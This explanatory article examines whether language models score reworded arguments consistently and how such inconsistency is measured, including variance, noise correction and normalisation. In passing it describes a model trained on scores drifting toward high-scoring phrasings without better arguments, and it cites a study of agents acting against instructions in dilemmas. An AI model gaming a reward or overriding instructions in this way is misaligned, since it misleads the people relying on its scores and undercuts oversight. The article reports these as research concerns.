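# Do language models score the same argument the same way when it is reworded, and does training for consistency and ranking help?

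## What a plausibility score is and how a language model gives one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. One thing people ask them to grade is arguments: someone supplies a claim and a reason for or against it, and the model answers with a number for how good the reason is. Take the claim "The use of robotics in manufacturing leads to better product quality", which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, give as an example from their fact-checking test set. Here is one argument for it in three wordings:

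- Robots repeat a movement with less variation than people do, so fewer parts come out faulty.
- Fewer parts come out faulty with robots, because their movements vary less than a person's.
- A person's movements vary more than a robot's, and so robots turn out fewer faulty parts.

Suppose a model rates these three wordings of the same reason at 0.80, 0.78 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last wording lowers the score by about a quarter of the scale. Now suppose the model gives a higher score, 0.85, to a much worse argument: "Factories with robots look modern, and modern factories make good things." A model can have one of these problems without the other. If it answered 0.5 to everything, rewording would never change its scores, but they couldn't be used to tell good arguments from bad.

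A claim here is a statement that could be true or false. An argument is a short text that gives a reason to accept the claim (supporting it) or reject it (attacking it). A plausibility score is a number, here between 0 and 1, that a model gives to rate how convincing or credible an argument is. Freedman and colleagues compute it from the claim, the argument and whether the argument supports or attacks the claim. They call it a base score when it rates one argument alone, before the arguments for and against are weighed.

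The inputs must include the claim, because an argument is only good or bad as a reason for something. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, illustrate this with an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. The objection is that utilitarianism breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. This is a sensible objection to the bare theory, but it is nearly irrelevant when an author has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases.

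### Plausibility, truth and persuasion

Even a simple statement can be plausible without being true. *PROBELM* (Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Brazilian footballer Marcelo. On 25 July 2011 the statement "Marcelo is Spanish" was false, but it was far more plausible than "Marcelo is Chinese", because he had played for a Spanish club since 2007 and Spanish law lets Brazilians apply for citizenship after two years of residence. Spain granted him citizenship the next day. Yuan and colleagues tested ten models and found that the most factually accurate were not necessarily the best at ranking such statements by plausibility.

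An argument can also be true but give very poor support for its claim. For example, it may be true that factories with robots look modern, but that can still be a very poor reason. In practice, a single score often combines truth and support. The prompt that Freedman and colleagues use asks for a percentage based on how well the argument supports or refutes the claim and on the argument's "correctness, accuracy, and truthfulness". A low score could therefore mean that the argument is false or that it is irrelevant, and nobody can tell which from the number.

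Cooper and colleagues measure these things separately. In their dataset, human experts gave each of 951 critiques of short position texts separate ratings for strength, correctness, clarity and several other qualities. One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers usually hold to be impossible. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts rated its strength at 0.00, 0.00 and 0.10. Another critique opens with the same sentence but places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. All three experts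 rated its strength at 1.00.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique a strength of 0.9. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest errors on the dataset and call it fairly typical, in that the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. The critique is short, clear and similar to a well-known objection, so many human readers would probably find it persuasive, even though it is not a strong argument.

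*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses an established division of argument quality into logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Logical quality concerns whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is the power to persuade an audience, and it covers emotional appeal, clarity, tone and arrangement. Dialectical quality is about helping to resolve a disagreement. Because tone and arrangement are features of wording, rewording an argument should change a score for its persuasive effect but not a score for the reason itself. A prompt that only asks how "convincing" an argument is doesn't specify which of these two scores the model should give.

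### Ways of getting a number out of a model

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. All the methods below use these probabilities, but they differ in whether they return the same number each time and in how small a difference they can register.

| Method | Same number on every run? | How fine is the scale? |
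|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text | Yes | Continuous |
| Percentage the model writes out | Only if the model always takes its most probable token | Whole numbers at best, with many ties |
| Expected value over score tokens | Yes, unless the model first writes out randomly sampled reasoning | Continuous |
| Trained regression layer | Yes | Continuous |
| Pairwise comparisons | Not if the model samples its answers | Continuous scores, built from answers of "A", "B" or "Tie" |

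**Likelihood.** The oldest method does not ask the model anything. It feeds in the text and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(\text{text}) = \sum_{i} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token. Yuan and colleagues rank their scenarios by a closely related measure, perplexity, which averages over the tokens and is lower for more probable text. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) bases its conclusion on a comparison of summed log-probabilities with direct questions to the model. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*. They tried both approaches with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2 and measured agreement with reference rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Asking the model in words did better for the typical colours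 of objects (0.57 against 0.50), but likelihood did better for open-ended everyday questions (0.45 against 0.29).

In all these tests, the wording hardly changes between candidates. They compare "Marcelo is Spanish" with "Marcelo is Chinese", or a black penguin with a green one, so most of the difference in likelihood has to come from the content. Free-form arguments can differ much more in wording, which also affects their likelihood. For example, a cliché may be very probable as text but a poor reason.

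**A written percentage.** Another way to get a score is to ask the model for one. Freedman and colleagues tell the model to reply with only a number between 0% and 100%. They also tell it that it can "err on the side of caution" and give moderate values when unsure, which probably pushes scores towards the middle. If the software samples each token at random according to its probability, the same prompt can produce different numbers on different runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that the scores of judge models (language models that rate or compare texts) vary so much between runs that in the worst case they are "almost arbitrary". Always taking the most probable token removes the variation caused by random sampling.

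Asking for a percentage does not necessarily give a finer score, because models seem to use only some of the available values. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of responses of which people had preferred one. On a nine-point scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave both responses the same most probable score in 17 percent of pairs. On a 99-point scale, such ties rose to 20 percent. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 35 to 24 percent.

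**The expected value.** The model has a probability for every possible score at the moment it is about to write one, and a single pass through the network is enough to read them all. Weighting each score $k$ by its probability $p(k)$ gives an average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} k \, p(k)$$

Suppose that for one wording of the robot argument a model puts probability 0.6 on a score of 7 out of 9 and 0.4 on 8, and for another wording it puts 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 4. The most probable score is 7 both times, so the written scores agree. But the averages are 7.4 and 5.8, or 0.80 and 0.60 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, a large inconsistency that the written scores hide. Written scores can also exaggerate a small change. If the probabilities of 7 and 8 shift from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the written score rises by a whole point while the average rises by 0.02. A model's measured stability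 under rewording therefore depends partly on how the scores are extracted. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes more generally that taking only the most probable score can give the same output for different distributions.

The extra detail is useful, at least for the mid-2024 models that Wang and colleagues tested. The average matched human preferences better than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Even on the pairs that GPT-4o tied on the nine-point scale, its average was correct about 72 percent of the time. Having the model reason in writing first often made its judgments worse, because its scores then follow from one line of thought and the distribution narrows around a single score. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time on the benchmark RewardBench, the average was 79.3 percent accurate without written reasoning and 72.7 percent accurate with it.

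In a two-option version, which *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses as its baseline, the model must answer yes or no, and the score is the probability of the "yes" tokens divided by the combined probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens. All such methods depend on access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read every probability, but the commercial interface discussed in *Auditing the Judge* exposes only the 20 most probable tokens.

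Before a model computes token probabilities, it holds a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Freedman and colleagues' base score model is a small network trained to turn this list into one number between 0 and 1. The network outputs the score directly, so the model doesn't have to sample it as text. But the network has to learn what a good score is from examples, so its scores depend on where those examples come from. Cui and colleagues also use a model's internal representation, but without training a network. They measure how much the representation of a sentence changes when they add a detail, on the theory that "black" changes a sentence about a penguin less than "green" does.

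A score can also come from comparing arguments, without asking the model for a number. Ocampo and colleagues showed 12 models two arguments on the same topic and had them answer "A", "B" or "Tie". A statistical procedure, the Bradley-Terry model, then turned thousands of answers into a strength for each argument. They sampled the answers, repeated every comparison three times and took the majority; at most 7.75 percent of labels differed between runs. These scores are relative to the other arguments in the pool, so a new rewording has no score until it has been compared with other arguments.

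### Should rewordings get the same number?

Researchers disagree about whether likelihoods track the meaning of a text or also depend on its form. The dispute comes from work that compares language models across languages by measuring how well a model predicts the same text in, say, English and German. These comparisons are treated as fair because the meaning is constant. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) point out in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* that if the measures tracked meaning, or were at least unaffected by form, paraphrases within one language should get roughly equal values.

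They then used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions, to check how often the choice of German version decides which language looks easier. Human translators had paraphrased two of the four versions as much as possible. A sentence counted as inconsistent if its English value fell inside the range of its German values, which happened for 47 to 52 percent of sentences, depending on the measure and the model.

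*Apples to Apples?* (2026) criticizes the assumption that models should assign similar probabilities to paraphrases, which it attributes to Poelman and de Lhoneux. Paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. "Do you know how to play chess?" asks about knowledge of the rules, whereas "Can you play chess?" might also ask whether there is a board in the house. The paper finds no theoretical reason to expect two paraphrases to be closer in probability than a sentence and its translation.

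This is a little unfair to Poelman and de Lhoneux, who stated a conditional, tested it and found that it failed. Both sides accept that likelihood depends on form, but they disagree about what it can still be used for. *Apples to Apples?* defends the summed likelihood of whole sentences, provided the translations are faithful and there are plenty of them. Its rankings of English against German were unstable for samples of 1 to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. That may well be enough for comparing languages, but it doesn't help someone who wants to score a single argument.

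There is also a simple reason why likelihoods should differ. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different ways to express one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. An idea with many common phrasings has to share its probability among them. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) likewise treats a string's probability as a product of both the message and the way it comes out in words. In the simplest case, where a text can carry only one message,

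$$P(\text{text}) = P(\text{message}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{message})$$

and two rewordings share the first factor but not the second. A model that gave them different likelihoods would be doing its job correctly.

A plausibility rating is supposed to measure how good a reason is, so two texts that give the same reason have the same correct rating, even if nobody knows what it is. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped create the dataset that includes the Aunt Dahlia example, bases a research proposal on this. People who disagree about whether insects are conscious, and don't know how to grade a model's answer, can still agree that the model should give similar answers to two equivalent versions of the question, on average over many samples. Averaging is needed because sampled scores vary even when the wording stays the same, and that variation should not be attributed to the rewording.

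The chess example does carry over in one respect. If a rewording subtly changes the reason, a change in the score may be correct, so requiring the same score is justified only if the two texts are equivalent.

### Where the scores go

In the claim-verification system that Freedman and colleagues built, a model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a formula uses the base scores to give the claim a strength between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, the verdict is false if the strength is one third or below, true if it is two thirds or above, and uncertain in between. If a claim's strength is close to a cut-off, slightly rewording one argument could change the verdict. Such a system is appealing because users can inspect the arguments and scores behind each decision, and they would have good reason to object if swapping in a synonym changed the outcome.

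Language models are also used to judge debate speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this, which involves assessing argument strength, relevance, organisation and style. It is fair to mark style in a debate, but if phrasing also affects the mark for argument strength, style is counted twice.

Consistent scoring probably matters most when the score is used as a reward in training. Freedman and colleagues also train the model that writes the arguments, rewarding it based on the verdict that the scored arguments produce. If some phrasings of the same reason reliably score higher than others, this training can push the model towards those phrasings without improving its arguments.

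## When two wordings count as the same argument

Two wordings are equivalent here if they give the same reason for the same claim. Suppose $f(c, a, r)$ is a model's score for argument $a$, where $r$ records whether the argument supports or attacks claim $c$. For two wordings $a$ and $a'$, the requirement of equal scores is

$$a \equiv_c a' \;\Rightarrow\; f(c, a, r) = f(c, a', r)$$

The symbol $\equiv_c$ means "gives the same reason with respect to the claim $c$". The definition has to include the claim because whether a difference in meaning matters depends on the claim. "These robots weld more evenly than people" and "These orange robots weld more evenly than people" don't mean exactly the same thing, but they are the same argument for a claim about product quality.

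Two wordings therefore don't need identical meanings to meet the requirement. Researchers often test for identical meaning with two-way entailment, where each text must follow from the other. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, found this too strict for their purposes and used label-preserving paraphrases instead. Their texts include sentences that make a hypothesis more or less likely, much as an argument supports or attacks a claim. A rewording must keep the correct label ("strengthens" or "weakens"), contradict nothing in the context and fit the situation described. For the hypothesis that a man at a grocery checkout is smiling, they accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording of "The man got a discount".

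That is fine for a label but not for a numerical score. Both sentences make a smile more likely, but "a discount" could mean half price, which is a better reason to smile than 10 percent off. A model that scored them 0.7 and 0.6 might be right both times. Plausibility scores need a standard between these two. The premises, how firmly the text asserts them and how they bear on the claim must stay the same, but details that don't matter to the claim may change.

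### Five hard cases

These pairs all concern the claim that robots in manufacturing lead to better product quality.

| Change | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | In some factories, robots have cut the number of faulty parts. | Robots have cut the number of faulty parts. |
| Vaguer noun | Robots vary less than people do, so fewer parts come out faulty. | Robots vary less than people do, so fewer things go wrong. |
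| Added example | Robots vary less than people do, so fewer parts come out faulty. | Robots vary less than people do, so fewer parts come out faulty. In car plants, for example, robot welders leave fewer weak joints. |
| More confident tone | Robots may well improve quality, because their movements vary less than a person's. | Robots obviously improve quality, because their movements vary less than a person's. |
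| Translation | Robots repeat a movement with less variation than people do, so fewer parts come out faulty. | Roboter wiederholen eine Bewegung mit weniger Abweichung als Menschen, deshalb sind weniger Teile fehlerhaft. |

Dropping the hedge "in some factories" could reasonably raise or lower the score, because the sentence would then support the claim better if it were true, but it would also be less likely to be true. The rating guide by Cooper and colleagues has a similar case. Someone argues that perfect memory makes AI agents "potentially very dangerous", and a critic replies that it doesn't necessarily make them dangerous. The reply is almost irrelevant, because the first person never said "necessarily". If a paraphraser deleted that word from the reply, the reply would directly contradict the argument.

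The vaguer noun can justify a lower score, because the "things" that go wrong might be injuries or power cuts, which have little to do with the product's quality.

The added example can also justify a change in score. A true example is further evidence. For a false one, Cooper and colleagues would usually lower the correctness rating but not the strength rating, unless the example changes what the argument seems to mean. Their raters disagreed about a critique whose opening point was right but whose example was so wrong that it made the text more confusing.

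A higher score for the confident wording would be an error. Cooper and colleagues treat "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" as equally strong if the same reasons follow, though they acknowledge that the difference may affect correctness. So if the prompt also covers correctness, as the one Freedman and colleagues use does, a slightly lower score for the wording with "obviously" could be reasonable.

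A faithful translation gives the same reason, so a change in score would probably come from how well the model handles German. But the translation in the table isn't quite faithful. "Abweichung" can also mean deviation from a target, which a badly adjusted robot can have even if it repeats the same wrong movement perfectly. "Streuung", which means scatter, would be closer.

### Is clarity part of the argument?

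A clumsy rewording may deserve a lower score, since clarity is arguably part of what makes an argument good. On the debate site Kialo, users suggest edits to each other's claims, and moderators accept or reject them. Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Learning From Revisions*, collected these edits, and two of the three researchers judged a sample of 315. They agreed that 93 percent improved the claim and only 2 percent made it worse. One edit replaced "function better" with "navigate the world better" in a claim about how dogs help disabled people. Another corrected "insure" to "ensure".

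These figures overstate the effect of wording, because 95 of the 315 edits added or corrected links, which provide evidence. The judges also presumably knew which version was later. But the objection applies to logic as well as style. When one researcher rated the same pairs on 15 aspects of quality, edits meant to clarify a claim tended to go with gains in relevance, a logical quality (a correlation of 0.44).

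One reply is to restrict the rewordings to ones that are about as clear as the original. This makes the requirement fair but leaves out much of the variety in how people write. Another reply is to score clarity separately, as Cooper and colleagues do. Their clarity rating measures how precisely a careful reader can pin down the meaning, so a dense but rigorous proof gets full marks, and clumsy wording doesn't lower the rating as long as the meaning is recoverable.

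The separation is incomplete, however, because a text's strength rating also falls if readers can't tell whether its argument is good or bad. The overall rating also depends on the writing. A perfect refutation might get 0.5 instead of 1.0 if the text is rambling, unclear and full of errors. Oesterheld uses overall ratings to test consistency, so some small differences between rewrites could be correct. Freedman and colleagues ask for a single rating of how "compelling" a case the argument makes, with no separate clarity score, so they can only meet the objection by restricting the rewordings.

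### Making and checking the rewordings

Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write three rewordings of each argument, producing 2,330 paraphrase groups for training and 150 for testing. They assume that the rewordings are equivalent and report no human check, because they consider paraphrasing relatively simple for a language model. Their arguments are also short, ideally one sentence each, which probably helps. They were stricter with their data ranking arguments by strength, requiring a second model to reproduce GPT-5's ordering twice.

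Models make some mistakes when rewording text, though apparently not many. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 model-written rewordings of test questions. Numbers changed in 3.25 percent of them, and 1.5 percent broke off mid-sentence. Others did some of the reader's reasoning, for example by turning "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" into "the remaining 3". Eight questions had identical rewordings, which make a model look more consistent than it is. A program can compare numbers automatically, but detecting a missing qualifier such as "usually" would require a different check.

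Language models can do some of this checking. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions and discarded any version that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original. The same model checked that each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model tested whether the original and the reworded version entailed each other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the dataset, asked the same question. Without a human check, agreement between models is hard to interpret, because they might all share a blind spot. *The Wording Effect* (2026) acknowledges this possibility, although its results barely changed when different models did the checking.

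Oesterheld had models write 398 rewrites of critiques and approved them by hand. These change the wording only slightly, which makes them more likely to be equivalent but also makes the test easier. Srikanth and colleagues paid people to write paraphrases and showed them, as they typed, how much their words overlapped with the original. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase in context. On a sample of 100, four checkers agreed well about which ones to accept (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure than model-written ones did. Srikanth and colleagues' method is probably the best for finding varied but valid rewordings, but it is also the most laborious.

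Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, relied on a small model as a filter. They study guard models, which check whether a chatbot's replies are safe. The same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen 1.5, wrote the paraphrases of the replies and decided which ones to keep. To validate this filter, they ran it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a rating of 4 or more as a match. They could also require a minimum confidence before accepting a "yes" from the filter:

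| Minimum confidence | Pairs accepted | Wrongly accepted | Share of true matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 301 | 108 | 57.1% |
| 0.95 | 59 | 10 | 14.5% |
| 0.98 | 24 | 2 | 6.5% |

At the lowest setting, more than a third of the accepted pairs were not matches. According to the main text, the filter is over 90 percent precise on high-similarity pairs. With this definition of a match, however, only the strictest settings are that precise, and they discard nearly all the valid paraphrases. The confidence requirement is optional according to the appendix, so it is unclear how many bad paraphrases entered the training data.

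The share of accepted paraphrases that were wrong was probably well below a third. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were true matches, but most paraphrases a model writes should be valid. If nine in ten were valid and the filter made errors at the same rates as on the test pairs, only about 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases would be wrong. The share could be higher, because a failed paraphrase is usually a near miss, which is harder to spot than a random mismatch, and a model that misses a distinction when writing may miss it again when checking. Even a rating of 4 allows minor differences, which could include a dropped hedge.

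### Rewording the instructions instead

Many studies of judge models keep the text the same and reword the question about it. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ask "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" about the same statement. This leaves much less to check, because they have 880 items but only 20 instructions, whereas someone who rewords arguments has to check every new text.

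Reworded instructions must still require the same judgement. Bellibatlu and colleagues automatically check that both versions offer the same answers and that neither reverses the question, but note that these checks don't prove both versions require the same judgement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between its reworded prompts. Three annotators also judged whether each pair required the same evaluation task. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) is stricter and allows only typos, line breaks and synonyms, because a restructured prompt is effectively "a new measurement instrument".

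A model's scores could be stable when the argument is reworded but not when the scoring prompt is, or the reverse. Freedman and colleagues reword only the arguments and keep the prompt fixed, so their consistency results don't show whether scores would change if the prompt were reworded. If the new prompt asked how logically sound an argument is instead of how compelling it is, the score often should change.

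### What happens when a change of meaning goes unnoticed

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction reversed what the answers meant. A judge that followed both instructions correctly would have given opposite answers, which the benchmark counted as instability. The error raised the measured disagreement of every judge.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with arguments. Let $q_i$ be the correct score for wording $i$ and $e_i$ the model's error. If the errors are unrelated to the correct scores, then on average

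$$\text{Var}(\text{scores}) = \text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)$$

In a valid paraphrase group, the correct scores $q_i$ are all equal, so only the judge's errors contribute to inconsistency. But suppose one of three rewordings has lost an important qualification, and the correct scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. A perfect judge would have an inconsistency of 0.02 on this group. If one group in ten were like this and the rest were valid, the judge's average inconsistency would be 0.002.

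A consistency loss penalises this variance, so on this group it would push all three scores towards the same value, and the scorer would learn to ignore the missing qualification. Occasional random errors in the paraphrases might do little harm, but if the paraphrasing model regularly drops words like "usually", the scorer will learn to ignore them.

One of the guard models gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and the supposed paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. Only the first would keep out people who have permission, so at least part of this gap may be justified. After Pinneri and Louizos trained the model for consistency, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44.

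Researchers also need rewordings that should change a model's answer, to find out whether it has become insensitive to meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such a test on 1,000 health conversations. A model rewrote the marking criteria to mean the opposite, while the conversation and the reply stayed the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8 percent of pairs with Gemma as the judge and 32.2 percent with Llama. Some of the rewritten criteria may have been faulty, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. A judge that gives the same verdict when its criteria are reversed would also look very stable in a test that used only paraphrases.

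## Measuring how much scores change with wording

Suppose a model scores three wordings of the same argument at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The mean is 0.70, and the scores lie 0.10, 0 and 0.10 away from it. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

$$\frac{0.10^2 + 0^2 + 0.10^2}{3} \approx 0.0067$$

Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.08. This is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the scores. To get one inconsistency figure for a model, Freedman and colleagues take the variance within each of their 150 test groups and average the results. For $G$ paraphrase groups of $n$ wordings each,

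$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (t_{gi} - \bar{t}_g)^2$$

where $t_{gi}$ is the score of wording $i$ in group $g$ and $\bar{t}_g$ is the group's mean score.

Squaring the distances stops increases and decreases from cancelling out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much this cancelling can hide. Three judge models rated the safety of chatbot replies. Rewording their instructions hardly changed the average rating, so wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance. But the same instructions affected the judges' ratings differently, which accounted for another 12.4 percent.

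Squaring also gives large changes extra weight. Scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20 have a variance of 0.109, about 16 times that of the first example. If 9 groups out of 150 looked like this and the scores in the other 141 never changed, the inconsistency would be about 0.0065. A model with scores like 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in every group would get almost the same figure, so it helps to look at the worst groups as well as the average.

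Some researchers compare wordings in pairs instead. In the first example, the pairs differ by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, so the mean squared difference is 0.02, which is three times the variance. For a group of $n$ wordings, the general rule is

$$\text{mean squared difference between pairs} = \frac{2n}{n-1} \times \text{variance}$$

Freedman and colleagues report an inconsistency of 0.013 for a model that they only prompted for percentages. With three wordings per argument, that equals a mean squared difference of 0.039 between the scores of two wordings, or a typical gap of about 0.20.

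Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which would raise the variance in the first example by half, to 0.010. This estimates how much scores would vary over all the wordings the paraphraser might have written, rather than how much these three scores vary. The smaller divisor corrects for the three scores lying closer to their own mean than to the mean over all possible wordings.

The consistency loss that Freedman and colleagues use in training divides by $n$. They describe their test measure only as a variance, so it could divide by $n$ or $n-1$. The choice of divisor doesn't affect their comparisons of models on the same groups, because it multiplies every result by the same factor, but it matters when comparing studies or when groups differ in size. With $n$ as the divisor, the measured variance averages half the true variance for groups of two and 80 percent for groups of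 five.

### Separating wording from chance

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how much sampled scores vary when the text stays the same by running two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 questions. Differences between runs on the same question made up 44.7 percent of the variance in scores.

Suppose a judge's scores don't depend on wording at all, but vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. Scoring each of three wordings once will give an average within-group variance of 0.0067, the same as in the first example, but all of it will be due to chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly warns that researchers who take one output per prompt may attribute differences between runs to the prompt.

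Averaging several runs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Oesterheld subtracts the remaining error, using a method from Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Let $X$ be the judge's score for one wording on a single run and $Y$ its score for another wording. The aim is to estimate $(E[X] - E[Y])^2$, the squared difference between the scores that the judge gives on average. With $m$ runs of each wording, the obvious estimate is $(\bar{X} - \bar{Y})^2$, the squared difference between the two sample means. But for any random quantity $Z$,

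$$E[Z^2] = (E[Z])^2 + \text{Var}(Z)$$

Let $Z$ be $\bar{X} - \bar{Y}$. Its expected value is $E[X] - E[Y]$. The runs are independent, so the variances of the two means add up, and averaging over $m$ runs divides each variance by $m$. Therefore

$$E[(\bar{X} - \bar{Y})^2] = (E[X] - E[Y])^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y)}{m}$$

The last term is how much too high the obvious estimate is on average, so subtracting it corrects the estimate. The true variances are unknown, but we can estimate them from the same runs (with $m-1$ as the divisor) if each wording has at least two runs.

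For the imaginary judge, the excess is 0.02 with one run per wording and 0.001 with 20 runs. Even an excess of 0.001 is not negligible, because it corresponds to a gap of about 0.03 between the scores. Oesterheld took 20 to 40 samples per wording, with more for the noisier judges.

The corrected estimate of the squared difference can be negative, although the true squared difference can't be. Suppose 20 runs of each wording give mean scores of 0.70 and 0.71, and both wordings have a variance of 0.01 between runs. The estimate is then $0.0001 - 0.001 = -0.0009$. Negative estimates are to be expected when wording has little or no effect. If the true difference is zero, the estimates average out to zero, so some must be negative.

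In practice, even averages over many pairs can come out negative. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted an AI agent to react to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to harm its user, so that a blackmailer could switch to the harmless threat without losing leverage. They also checked whether this changed the agent's reactions to ordinary threats. For two of their methods, the estimated average squared change over about 100 scenarios was negative for several models, which suggests that any change was too small to detect.

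*CyclicJudge* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero when measuring how much scores vary between a model's different replies, and notes that these zeros mean "negligible", not "exactly absent". This is reasonable for a single reported figure. But replacing negative estimates for individual groups before averaging them makes the average too high, because the negative estimates no longer offset the overestimates.

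Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, apply a similar correction to decisions. They put AI agents in dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak against instructions, and measured how often each agent acted. They tested each dilemma at five levels of severity, with five wordings per level, and ran every version 100 times. In the most extreme case, changing the wording at the same level of severity changed the rate of acting by 99 percentage points. With 100 runs, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 points, so chance can't explain this gap.

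Libert and colleagues set negative estimates to zero at each level before averaging, which introduces a small bias. On their stability scale from 0 to 1, an agent that acted half the time regardless of wording would typically score about 0.95 instead of 1.

Oesterheld uses the squared difference between two average scores because it has an unbiased estimator. The absolute difference would be more natural to report, but it probably doesn't have one. Taking the square root at the end gives a rough idea of the typical gap, but the result is no longer unbiased.

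Scorers that return the same number on every run, such as a trained regression layer, don't need the correction. Comparing one of them with a judge that samples its answers, without correcting the judge's figure for chance, makes the judge look more sensitive to wording than it is.

### Low variance without better judgement

Giving every argument the same score is not the only way for a model to look consistent without judging any better. It can also use a narrower range of scores. Suppose every score $s$ moves towards the middle by a factor $k$:

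$$s' = 0.5 + k\,(s - 0.5)$$

All differences between scores shrink by $k$, so the variance shrinks by $k^2$. In one of the versions that Freedman and colleagues trained, inconsistency was 0.007 instead of the prompted model's 0.013. The same drop would result from simply shrinking the prompted model's scores by

$$k = \sqrt{0.007 / 0.013} \approx 0.73$$

Scores that used to run from 0 to 1 would then run from about 0.13 to 0.87, but the model would be no better at recognising that two texts give the same reason. The raw variance can't show whether the training narrowed the scores in this way. Freedman and colleagues also report rank agreement, which would reveal a model that gives every argument the same score but not one that uses a narrower range, because shrinking the range leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

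Oesterheld had to deal with this problem when testing randomly generated prompts. Some of them happened to contain only examples with very low ratings, and a judge that copies those examples will rate everything low and look very consistent. The solution was to divide by the spread, here the variance of the judge's scores across the whole dataset:

$$\text{normalised inconsistency} = \frac{\text{average corrected squared difference within groups}}{\text{variance of scores across the dataset}}$$

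Shrinking the scores multiplies the numerator and denominator by $k^2$, so the ratio stays the same. This is also true when the numerator is the within-group variance. If the prompted model's scores for different arguments had a variance of 0.09, its ratio would be 0.013/0.09, or 0.14. After shrinking, it would be 0.007/0.048, which is still about 0.14. But if training lowered the within-group variance to 0.007 and left the variance between arguments at 0.09, the ratio would fall to 0.08, which would be a real improvement. A judge that gives every argument the same score gets 0/0, which is undefined, so it gets no credit for consistency.

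Squaring the differences in the numerator also gives the ratio a natural reference point. The scores of two arguments chosen at random have a mean squared difference of twice the variance, so a ratio of 2 would mean that rewording an argument changes its score as much as replacing it with another chosen at random.

The spread in the denominator should also leave out chance variation, because otherwise a noisier judge would look more consistent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance of scores into the variance of the expected scores, which reflects differences between questions, and the average variance between runs on the same question. Only the differences between questions belong in the denominator. Using single-run scores at the noise level found in *The Coin Flip Judge?* would make the denominator about 1.8 times too large.

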